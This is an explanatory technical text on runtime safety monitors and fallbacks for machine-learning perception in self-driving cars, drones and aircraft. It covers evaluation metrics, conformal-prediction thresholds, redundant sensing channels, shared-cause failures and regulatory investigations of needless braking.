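Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that keep a monitor's benefits and costs apart. The developer first gives each perception output two values. The safety return describes how safe the events that follow it are, and the mission return describes how much of its job the system gets done. The measures are averages over all test inputs:

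- Safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it
- Residual hazard = safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the monitor
- Availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 for an error the monitor misses and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. In the example of a million encounters, the safety gain is 90/1,000,000, or 0.00009, the residual hazard is 0.00001, and the availability cost is about 0.01.

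This version treats a needless stop only as a loss of service. A developer can also account for its danger by lowering the safety return for each needless stop. If a needless stop is 1/200 as harmful as an uncaught error, the safety gain falls to 0.00004. If it is 1/50 as harmful, the gain is −0.00011, so the monitor makes the car less safe.

The simple version also counts all errors equally. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a 30 speed limit for a 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit.

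Their driving experiment shows how much these choices matter. In a simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with emergency braking. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or detected objects changed implausibly between frames, for instance by suddenly appearing ahead. The researchers ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain and sun flare.

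| How they judged the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the detection errors it caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By the accidents it prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When measured by detection errors, the monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Part of this loss came from the set-up, in which a stopped car never drove on, so one early false alarm ended the trip. A rule for leaving the fallback would have reduced the loss. The simulation also overstated the monitor's safety gain because the car stopped instantly.

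False alarms can also be dangerous. In another test, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rejects landing sites that seem to contain roads or buildings, and if no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. When the monitor wrongly rejects a good site, the drone may come down somewhere worse. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored each candidate site separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would land.

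Combining monitors catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested this on a vision system for landing aircraft that made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors in sequence rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but they also rejected usable images amounting to about 30% of all images. That works out to roughly three usable images rejected for every faulty one, even though errors were 2,000 times as common as in the example above.

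### Needless braking on the road

The calculation depends on h, the risk of a needless stop. Some field evidence on this risk comes from driver-assistance systems, which sometimes brake for no apparent reason. This braking does not come from a separate monitor, but it surprises following drivers in the same way as a needless stop triggered by one.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla supplied more than 25,000 further reports, some of them duplicates. Typically, the car was using adaptive cruise control at highway speed and lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by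 pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

Some of the data was consistent with a link to Tesla's switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists.

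Other investigations did find reports of crashes, and these concern automatic emergency braking, which can brake harder. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports about Daimler trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 alleged an injury and one involved a death. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* lists the trucks as Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 models from 2017 to 2022. A different braking system on the same models had a significantly lower claim rate, so the number of false alarms depends partly on the design.

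NHTSA also received 1,294 complaints about Honda CR-V and Accord cars, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With reports from Honda and other sources, the totals are 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, according to the NHTSA document reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA Upgrages Probe Into Inadvertent AEB Allegations From Honda CR-V and Accord*. The agency has similar cases on the Honda Insight and Passport and the Volkswagen Atlas.

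| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Stage of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no action required |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 (complaints to NHTSA only) | 31 | Upgraded to engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | Upgraded January 2025; pending in December 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 264 | 2 | Upgraded to engineering analysis |
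| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | Upgraded to engineering analysis, October 2025 |

At the engineering analysis stage, NHTSA examines a suspected defect in depth, which can lead to a recall. The dates for the Daimler trucks and the pending Honda case come from NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) and *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*.

About 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints and none of the Tesla reports. These percentages can't be used as crash rates or to estimate h, because nobody knows how many needless stops went unreported, and a driver is more likely to report one that ended in a crash. Publicity also affects reporting, since complaints about Tesla rose around a recall and news coverage. The crashes do show that h is not zero, and the figures are consistent with the idea that a brief, moderate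 slowdown that the driver can override is safer than hard braking.

False alarms can also make people stop using a system. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that some Honda owners who sued over needless braking had stopped driving their cars, although they could have switched the braking system off with a button. Switching it off also removes its protection against real obstacles. In April 2026 Honda welcomed the jury's decision in that case and said the allegations did not reflect the system's common real-world performance. In July, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new software for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs, because "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration.

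### Thresholds with a bounded miss rate

A developer can also choose what share of dangerous situations the system is allowed to miss, and set the alarm threshold to match. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold this way using few examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to systems that warn of danger.

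A particular system predicts how close another car will come. Its developer collects 19 situations that turned out to be dangerous and notes the gap that the system predicted in each. If the largest of these gaps was 12 metres, the developer sets the system to warn whenever it predicts a gap of 12 metres or less. When a new dangerous situation arises, of the same sort as the first 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest predicted gap. The chance that the new predicted gap exceeds 12 metres, and so triggers no warning, is therefore at most one in 20, or 5%.

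With n dangerous examples, the lowest miss rate this method can enforce is 1/(n + 1). More examples make the threshold less sensitive to a single odd case. If the system had predicted a gap of 40 metres in one of the 19 situations, it would have to warn at 40 metres and would raise many more false alarms. With 39 examples, the developer could use the second-largest predicted gap and still keep the miss rate to 2 in 40.

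Luo and colleagues' algorithm ranks each new situation against the dangerous examples in this way and warns unless the situation ranks among the safest. They proved that its miss rate is at most ε + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of dangerous examples and the developer chooses ε. For a 5% limit, they recommend about 30 dangerous examples. A standard statistical bound would require about 600 to show the same limit with 95% confidence. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of conformal prediction, because an exact calculation needs only 59 examples if a fixed threshold catches all of them.

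The limit applies only to misses. When Luo and colleagues replaced the safety score with random numbers in a robot grasping test, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but only because the system raised false alarms in 90 to 95% of safe cases. With the real score and a 5% limit, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Relaxing the limit to 10% reduced false alarms to 4%.

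On recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, the false-alarm rate was well below 1% with only 50 to 70 dangerous examples. Safe examples can reduce false alarms further. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system for a small drone used 25 unsafe flights together with safe ones. It raised fewer false alarms than versions that used only safe or only unsafe flights, and kept the same limit on misses.

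The limit on the miss rate is also an average, and misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They repeated one driving test 100 times with different random splits of the data and concluded that the miss rates stayed close to the target. But the variance they report at a 4% target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. Some of that spread probably comes from the small number of dangerous situations in each test.

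The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that the old examples and the new situation were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee still holds if dangerous situations become more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the dangerous examples. It fails if the system's predictions for those situations shift. Suppose the developer collected the 19 examples on dry roads, and rain makes the system overestimate gaps. Dangerous situations that used to produce predictions below 12 metres may now produce predictions of 15, and the system will miss many of them without any sign that the 5% limit no longer holds.

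Even if the examples include rain, the miss rate in rain can be much higher than the average. If one in six dangerous situations occurs in rain, a system that misses 2% of them in dry weather and 20% in rain still meets the 5% limit overall. Luo and colleagues left both problems to future work. They shuffled all the recordings before dividing them into examples and test cases, so their driving tests could not show the effect of new conditions. They suggest collecting new examples when conditions change, which is feasible because the method needs so few. But the developer has to notice the change first, and the new examples must include dangerous situations.

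## A second, independent way of perceiving

A car moving at 45 mph must keep steering and braking after a monitor rejects a perception output, so it still needs information about what is on the road. Many designs therefore keep a second channel (another complete route from sensor data to output) running. The second channel helps only if it works when the first one fails and the system switches to it at the right moment.

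### Several sensors

The most common backup is another type of sensor. Cameras can read signs and distinguish colours but do badly in darkness and glare. Lidar measures distance by day and night, though fog scatters its light. Radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture.

In most cars, fusion software combines the sensors' measurements and determines which sensor prevails when they disagree. If it favours the wrong one, it can discard a correct detection of a pedestrian or keep a false one. Extra sensors also don't protect against errors in the software that interprets their data. The Uber car in Tempe had three kinds of sensor, but all their data went through the same labelling and prediction software.

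Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, keeps sensor data separate until later in processing. In its True Redundancy design, one subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye intends each to be good enough to drive the car by itself. The car still needs a rule for what to do when the two models differ.

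### Several models and a vote

With three or more channels, a component called a voter can compare the outputs and follow the majority. Suppose three models each miss 10% of objects and each report a false object in 1% of scenes, and their errors are independent. The results depend heavily on how many models must agree:

| Models needed to report an object | Objects missed | Scenes with a false object |
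|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Two-of-three voting improves on a single model in both columns, but it misses 28 times as many objects as the any-one rule. Two matching errors outvote the one correct output, as with the three sensors in the diagnostic graph.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a voter with a fallback that uses no AI. Several AI models process the sensor data in parallel. A component called the Function Monitor compares their lists of objects, but only within a "Safe Zone" around the car, which depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A majority of the models must confirm each object in this zone. If a model's output differs too much from the others in class, distance or size, the voter leaves it out of the combined result. As with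 all majority voting, a pedestrian whom only one model detects could be left out.

The second level of the design deals with scenes that might confuse all the AI models. An Anomaly Monitor checks the camera images for anything unlike the training data. If it finds something, a switch changes to the fallback channel, which clusters nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters. A rectangle counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

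Because this channel does not learn from examples, gaps in the training data cannot affect it. But its fixed shapes have limits, and a person lying on the road may not fit the cylinder. Switching to the fallback also depends on AI, since the Anomaly Monitor uses neural networks such as autoencoders. If the monitor detects nothing unusual in a scene that the main models get wrong, the fallback never takes over.

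Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, using one camera model and one lidar model. In the first test, they put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera model labelled the box a truck, while the lidar model registered a few points but did not label them. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Two models cannot form a majority, so the test did not show a voter excluding a faulty model while the car kept driving.

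In the second test, a person lay on the road in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The car would then have to stop for the person as it does for any pedestrian.

The evaluation consists of these staged scenes, although the paper's abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing". Each monitor was tested separately, and the paper reports no error rates. The researchers also say they have not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback channel. So far they have shown that the monitors can trigger an emergency stop, which a much simpler design could also do.

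### A trusted controller in reserve

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the classic form of such a switch. His Simplex design pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated normal flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747.

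The complex controller normally runs the system. Decision logic keeps checking the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. The car in the earlier example needs 33 metres to stop from 20 metres a second. If checking and brake delay together take half a second, the car covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake, so the logic has to switch by the time an obstacle is 43 metres away. A larger margin is safer, but it means the car switches away from the better controller more often.

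Simplex works well against faulty control, as long as the decision logic has trustworthy measurements. Perception is harder to protect this way. A self-driving car more often fails to detect an obstacle than miscalculates its stopping distance. When it misses an obstacle, nothing triggers the switch to the backup controller unless the decision logic has its own source of perception.

An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, sets out a similar pattern for aircraft with components that engineers cannot fully verify. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, applies this pattern at NASA's Ames Research Center to an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller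 turns these two numbers into steering commands.

A runtime monitor made of conventional software checks the system against nearly 30 rules. One rule forbids the aircraft to be well right of the centreline and still pointing right for more than ten seconds. Others check that the network's estimates do not freeze or jump around. If the network breaks a rule, the monitor switches to another network that can do the job, or to a verified fallback component if there is none. The switch can be gradual to avoid a jolt, and another rule limits how often the system can switch back and forth.

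He and Schumann had two networks to choose from. One steered better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. When dirt appears there, the monitor switches to the other network, which is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. Another rule allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The researchers added it because a network trained only on images from 9 a.m. effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway.

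The monitor can still choose the wrong network, because its rules use the position that the networks estimate, and that estimate may be wrong. The researchers added a navigation source such as GPS to improve the monitor, but they do not treat its measurements as verified. The networks also share a camera, so a camera failure would disable both. All the experiments took place in the X-Plane flight simulator, and the paper does not report how often the switch prevented a failure.

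### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a second channel in cars that carry passengers. In its published safety case, Zoox (2026) describes a main system that perceives the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. A separate collision checker then uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether the car can safely follow that path. If not, the checker intervenes. The Next Web (2026) calls this a veto.

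The company's patent applications describe how such a check could work, though the cars may not use exactly this method. In King, Packer and colleagues' *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (2022), the main system sends the second system its preferred path and a contingency path, such as one that slows the car. The second system checks whether a path avoids collisions, fits the car's current position and is physically possible. It selects the preferred path if that passes and otherwise turns to the contingency path. In King, Kling and colleagues' earlier *Perception Collision Avoidance* (2020), the second system can also take control and slow the car if the main system fails or a collision is imminent.

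A checker can be simpler than the main system because it only has to judge whether the car is about to hit something, not find a route or decide who goes first at a junction. It is not completely separate, though. Zoox's job notice *Software Engineer* (2026) describes a collision-avoidance system that processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning. If the checker and the main system use the same sensors, heavy dirt or fog could affect both at once, and deep learning can leave both with the same kinds of training gap.

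A checker with a veto can cause harm by intervening needlessly. In April 2024, a motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco after the vehicle's software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, according to NHTSA's published chronology. Zoox later issued a recall for unnecessary hard braking and attributed the fault to its driving software in general. The error may therefore have come from the main system rather than the checker, but needless braking by either one puts the following vehicle in the same danger.

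A checker can also intervene too late or not at all. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds over 40 mph, which could leave the robotaxi unable to avoid a collision. Whatever the checker did, the car's safeguards did not prevent the crash. A car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop, so a checker that intervenes only when a collision is imminent may leave too little room to stop.

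In May 2025 Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped or very slow car and let the car drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions that Zoox also has a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such a system can keep a car from making an injury worse, but it cannot prevent the first impact or warn about a person who is lying there for some other reason.

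The public evidence does not show how much the collision checker helps. Zoox's safety case gives no figures for how often the checker intervenes, how many collisions it prevents or how often it is wrong. Zoox told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given it high confidence in its overall risk estimate (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). But Axios notes that Zoox's safety framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

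### The arithmetic of shared errors

People who argue for a second channel usually start by multiplying the two channels' miss rates. If each channel misses one object in 1,000 miles and the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million miles.

Multiplying the two channels' miss rates would also greatly reduce testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses at most one object in a million miles, a developer needs about three million miles without a miss. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles per channel. Mobileye has used this kind of argument to claim that its two subsystems need far less driving data for validation than a single combined system would.

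But a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, breaks the multiplication. Reliability engineers often describe it with a "beta factor", the share β of each channel's failures that have a shared cause. If each channel misses an object with probability p per mile, the probability that both miss it is roughly:

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Together they give about one joint miss in 20,000 miles, roughly 50 times the rate of one in a million. Shared causes account for 98% of the joint misses, even though they cause only 5% of each channel's misses.

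Even a β of 0.1% would double the joint rate compared with full independence. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes also made it fail, because the joint rate would stay at about one in 20,000. Halving every channel's failure rate would only halve the joint rate. At this point, the developer gains more from removing a shared cause than from adding another channel.

A developer can estimate β by counting joint misses. Over 100,000 miles, the expected number is 0.1 if the channels are independent and about five if β is 5%. Comparing the channels does not reveal a joint miss, so someone has to check the recordings against better information, such as human labels, which takes far more work than logging disagreements.

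### Evidence that errors are shared

The classic evidence comes from conventional software. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written independently at two universities, all from one specification. They ran a million tests on the versions. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so keeping the teams apart was not enough to prevent shared failures.

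In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann looked for the same effect in neural networks by comparing the errors of image classifiers. They corrected for chance agreement, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time will often agree anyway. The networks still tended to err on the same images, regardless of their architecture, but their errors overlapped with human errors only slightly more than chance would predict. Two different network designs therefore give less protection than they seem to. The study used still pictures, so it does not give a value of β for cars.

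Different sensors should share fewer errors than different networks using one camera, but they can still fail together, as the camera and lidar did with the deer in Antonante and colleagues' simulation. Channels can also share a power supply, a clock, a map or a set of human labels. A mistaken requirement is especially hard to find. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and a second channel built to the same requirement could have repeated the error even with different sensors and code.

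The main argument for a fallback as simple as lidar clustering is that its errors have different causes from the main channel's. It may therefore be the better second channel even if it performs worse than the main channel on most scenes. Engineers should choose a second channel by how often it succeeds when the first one fails, rather than by its overall accuracy.

### How retraining can weaken a monitor

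Even a well-matched pair can drift apart, because developers keep retraining the main model. Safety engineers call the share of dangerous situations that a monitor detects and resolves its coverage. The accident rate of the whole car is then:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage can be measured once and safely reused each time the main model improves. They used a simulated car that a single neural network drove, from sensor input to steering. A separate monitor tracked obstacles using lidar and conventional software, and braked if a crash was about to happen.

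The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. They first let the network drive without the monitor and recorded every crash. Then they replayed each trip with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Each version therefore faced its own dangerous situations, and a false alarm earlier in the trip could not change what happened.

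The results for the second and fifth versions, in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, come to these figures per 100 kilometres:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 69 | 51 |
| Crashes the monitor prevented | 52 | 31 |
| Crashes that remained | 17 | 20 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |

Between these two versions, the network became 26% safer on its own, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often. The extra training removed many crashes that the monitor would have prevented and added a few that it could not prevent. A developer who reused the old coverage of 75% would have expected 13 crashes per 100 kilometres, but the actual rate was 20.

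A drop in coverage does not by itself make a car more dangerous. If training had removed only crashes that the monitor could prevent, coverage would have fallen while the number of remaining crashes stayed at 17. The car became less safe because the number of crashes that the monitor could not prevent also rose. Terrosi and colleagues found the same reversal between these two versions at all four traffic levels, although in the lightest traffic the difference was only about half a crash per 100 kilometres. With the same monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first.

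The simulated car crashed far more often than would be acceptable for a real one, and needless braking by the monitor could not cause crashes in the simulation. The researchers do not expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, so anyone making a safety argument cannot assume that it won't. How common the effect is in mature systems is unknown.

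Some ways of choosing training data may strengthen the effect. In the Connected Dependability Cage, the monitors select the scenes that developers use for retraining. The main models learn to handle the situations that the monitors can detect, while the errors that the monitors miss are never recorded. The car may well get safer, but the monitors will tend to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Terrosi and colleagues raise a similar question about using a monitor's alerts in training and leave it to future work.

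They advise testing the main model and its monitor together after every change to the model, which gives up much of the saving expected from testing them separately. Zoox says it updates its safety case and checks the combined risk before every safety-relevant software release. That is enough only if the tests run the new main system and the checker together, including on situations that the new version handles worse than the old one.

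## Reduced operation and automatic safe stops

A second channel may fail together with the first, and many machines have none. The machine must then rely on whatever information is still sound, which usually means doing less and often means stopping. Every option still requires some knowledge of the surroundings:

| Fallback | Benefit | What the machine still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shorter braking distance | How close the traffic behind is |
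| Widen margins | Position errors matter less | How much free space there is |
| Drop a function, such as lane changing | Avoids manoeuvres that rely on the doubtful data | Which functions rely on it |
| Stop in lane | Ends the motion quickly | The path ahead and the traffic behind |
| Pull over | Clears the traffic lane | Lane edges, free space, anyone beside or under the car |
| Return to base | Reaches a prepared place | Position, route and remaining energy |
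| Hold still | Adds no new movement | Whether anything is approaching or trapped |

Slowing down reduces how far ahead a car has to detect obstacles. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay and its perception is reliable only out to 30 metres, it can travel at no more than 16 m/s (36 mph) and still stop for a stationary obstacle. If fog cuts the range to 15 metres, the limit falls to about 11 m/s (24 mph).

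A vehicle can widen its safety margins to allow for position error only while it has room. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. Once its position error could reach 0.8 metres, it can't widen its margins any further within the lane and needs a different fallback.

### What counts as a safe state

Su, Kang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* that a Level 4 or 5 car should detect when it may be leaving its operational design domain and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving action that gets it there, such as pulling over. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the stop need only reduce the risk of a crash, so another course of action may be safer.

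Stopping on a hard shoulder is much less dangerous than stopping in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. The braking itself can also lead to a rear-end collision, as it did with the Zoox test vehicle.

Stopping is usually enough for a robot arm in a factory, because the work can wait and there is no traffic to hit it from behind. But if the arm stops while pressing someone against a table, it may keep pressing, and if it loses power, it may drop its load. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failed action can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. The robot then needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help.

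An aircraft on a taxiway can brake to a stop like a car, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop because it needs forward speed to stay up. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out, and it needs to know its position to stay in one place. Without a position estimate, a drone that the wind pushes sideways at a third of a metre per second drifts 20 metres in a minute. The safe state also changes during the flight. A drone that loses its vision just above a landing pad may be safest climbing away, while one over open fields may be safest landing.

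### Keeping a recovery route ready

A fallback that was available earlier may no longer be possible when a monitor raises an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a planner that prevents this. It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which software plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again with new measurements.

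The developer first sets a limit on the perception error that the planner must tolerate in normal operation. For a taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues allowed errors of up to 1.3 metres in its distance from the runway's centreline and 7 degrees in its heading. The developer also lists the measurements that remain accurate when perception fails, such as the aircraft's speed.

Next comes the recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe using only those measurements. A landed drone with its motors off is in such a state. Formally, a recovery policy π_R must keep the machine inside the recovery set X_R:

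f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R, for every state x in X_R and every disturbance w in W

Here f gives the machine's next state, g(x) is the set of reliable measurements, and W is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, such as gusts of wind.

During operation, the software repeats these steps:

1. The perception model estimates the machine's state, and a runtime monitor checks whether the estimate is reliable.
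2. If there is no alarm, the planner computes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must do so safely for every allowed disturbance and every perception error within the limit.
3. Both plans must begin with the same action. The machine carries out that action and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
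4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine follows the stored plan into the recovery set and then applies the recovery policy.

Because the first action is shared, the machine can start its fallback without a new perception estimate. The stored plan began from the last estimate that passed the check, and the machine has already completed the plan's first step.

This requirement restricts normal operation. For example, an aircraft might have to stay within 6 metres of the centreline and estimate that it is 3 metres away and parallel to it. Within the error limits, it could be 4.3 metres away and heading 7 degrees outward. It would then have 1.7 metres left and drift 0.12 metres outward for every metre it rolled, so it must be able to stop within about 14 metres. If the estimated distance from the centreline is 4 metres, the stopping distance must be under 6 metres, and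 the planner has to slow the aircraft or steer it back.

A larger error limit makes the planner more cautious all the time, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

### Tests with drones and a taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone using a camera to land. When its vision failed after 1.5 seconds, their planner aborted the landing and flew the drone into open space. A standard planner that assumed perception would keep working crashed the drone into the ground.

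In a second simulation, the drone had to cross a road, where it must not land. The planner kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and switched to a landing place on the far side once it found a safe route there. A comparison planner that looked for a landing route only after the vision had failed came down on the road, even though it started from the last good position estimate. Both drone tests used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

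A real monitor must raise the alarm no later than the first error outside the limit. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold with conformal prediction, as Luo and colleagues did. Successive camera frames from one trip are too similar to count as separate examples, so the researchers take only one example from each calibration run: the monitor's score when the error first exceeds the limit. The limit on missed faults is the same as in Luo and colleagues' method, with one term added for changed conditions:

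δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

The developer chooses δ, and N is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the situations at the first fault differ between calibration and real use, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested the whole system in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They trained a network on 40,000 runway images, all from clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately became much worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

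They then calibrated a monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others in changing weather, with braking as the fallback. The share of missed faults stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs stopped by the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

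The total variation distance could be large in a new kind of weather, and the developer has no good way to calculate it. Calibration also required the aircraft's true position, which is readily available in a simulator. The system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so each false alarm ends the trip.

The method is harder to apply in traffic because a stopped car can still be hit. In the test, a stopped aircraft counted as safe because the only danger was running off the edge of the runway. A car's developer must either exclude some collisions from the guarantee or find a recovery state that other drivers cannot make dangerous.

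### Repairing a plan after a missed object

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that stopping for every perception error is impractical, since many errors are harmless. It presents SPARQ, a network that evaluates whether the current plan is still safe given a particular error and suggests another plan if it is not.

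SPARQ receives the scene, the car's plan and a report from a separate perception monitor, which might give the estimated position and speed of a missed vehicle. The researchers trained it on recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset. They deleted a vehicle from a scene, had a planner choose paths, then restored the vehicle and scored those paths. They ranked avoiding collisions first, then staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. This calculation is too slow to run in a moving car, but the trained network approximates it 42 times a second.

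SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5% on scenes outside its training data. SPARQ is less disruptive than an automatic stop, but it gives no guarantee like that of Sinha and colleagues, and it makes its recovery plan only after the fault. It also depends on another monitor for the missed object's approximate location. The researchers supplied that location in the tests, so the error rates do not include mistakes by a real perception monitor.

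### When detection is not enough

The earlier calculation of when a monitor is worthwhile assumed that a stop always prevents the harm from a detected error. If the monitor detects a share d of dangerous errors in time and the fallback succeeds in a share s of those cases, together they prevent only:

share of harm prevented = d × s

If the monitor detects 90% of errors (d) and the fallback works in 50% of those cases (s), the system detects and safely handles 45% of errors. A perfect monitor would raise that share only to 50%, while a fallback that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. A weak fallback also makes false alarms harder to justify. In the example where an uncaught error had to be at least 111 times as likely to cause harm as a needless stop, a fallback that worked half the time would double the required ratio to 222.

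In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal before running out of fuel. They then introduced faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Their monitor predicts where a command will lead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or unable to finish. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

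They ran each version of the system 108 times:

| Monitor | Faults detected | Average fallbacks per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Checks the present state | 41% | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicts future states | 59% | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor that checked only the present state detected two-fifths of the faults but did not improve the result. It often intervened too late to save the mission. Predicting too few steps ahead had a similar effect. When the main monitor predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of future faults, but only 52% of missions were completed. Predicting four steps ahead lowered detection to 86% but raised mission completion to 72%.

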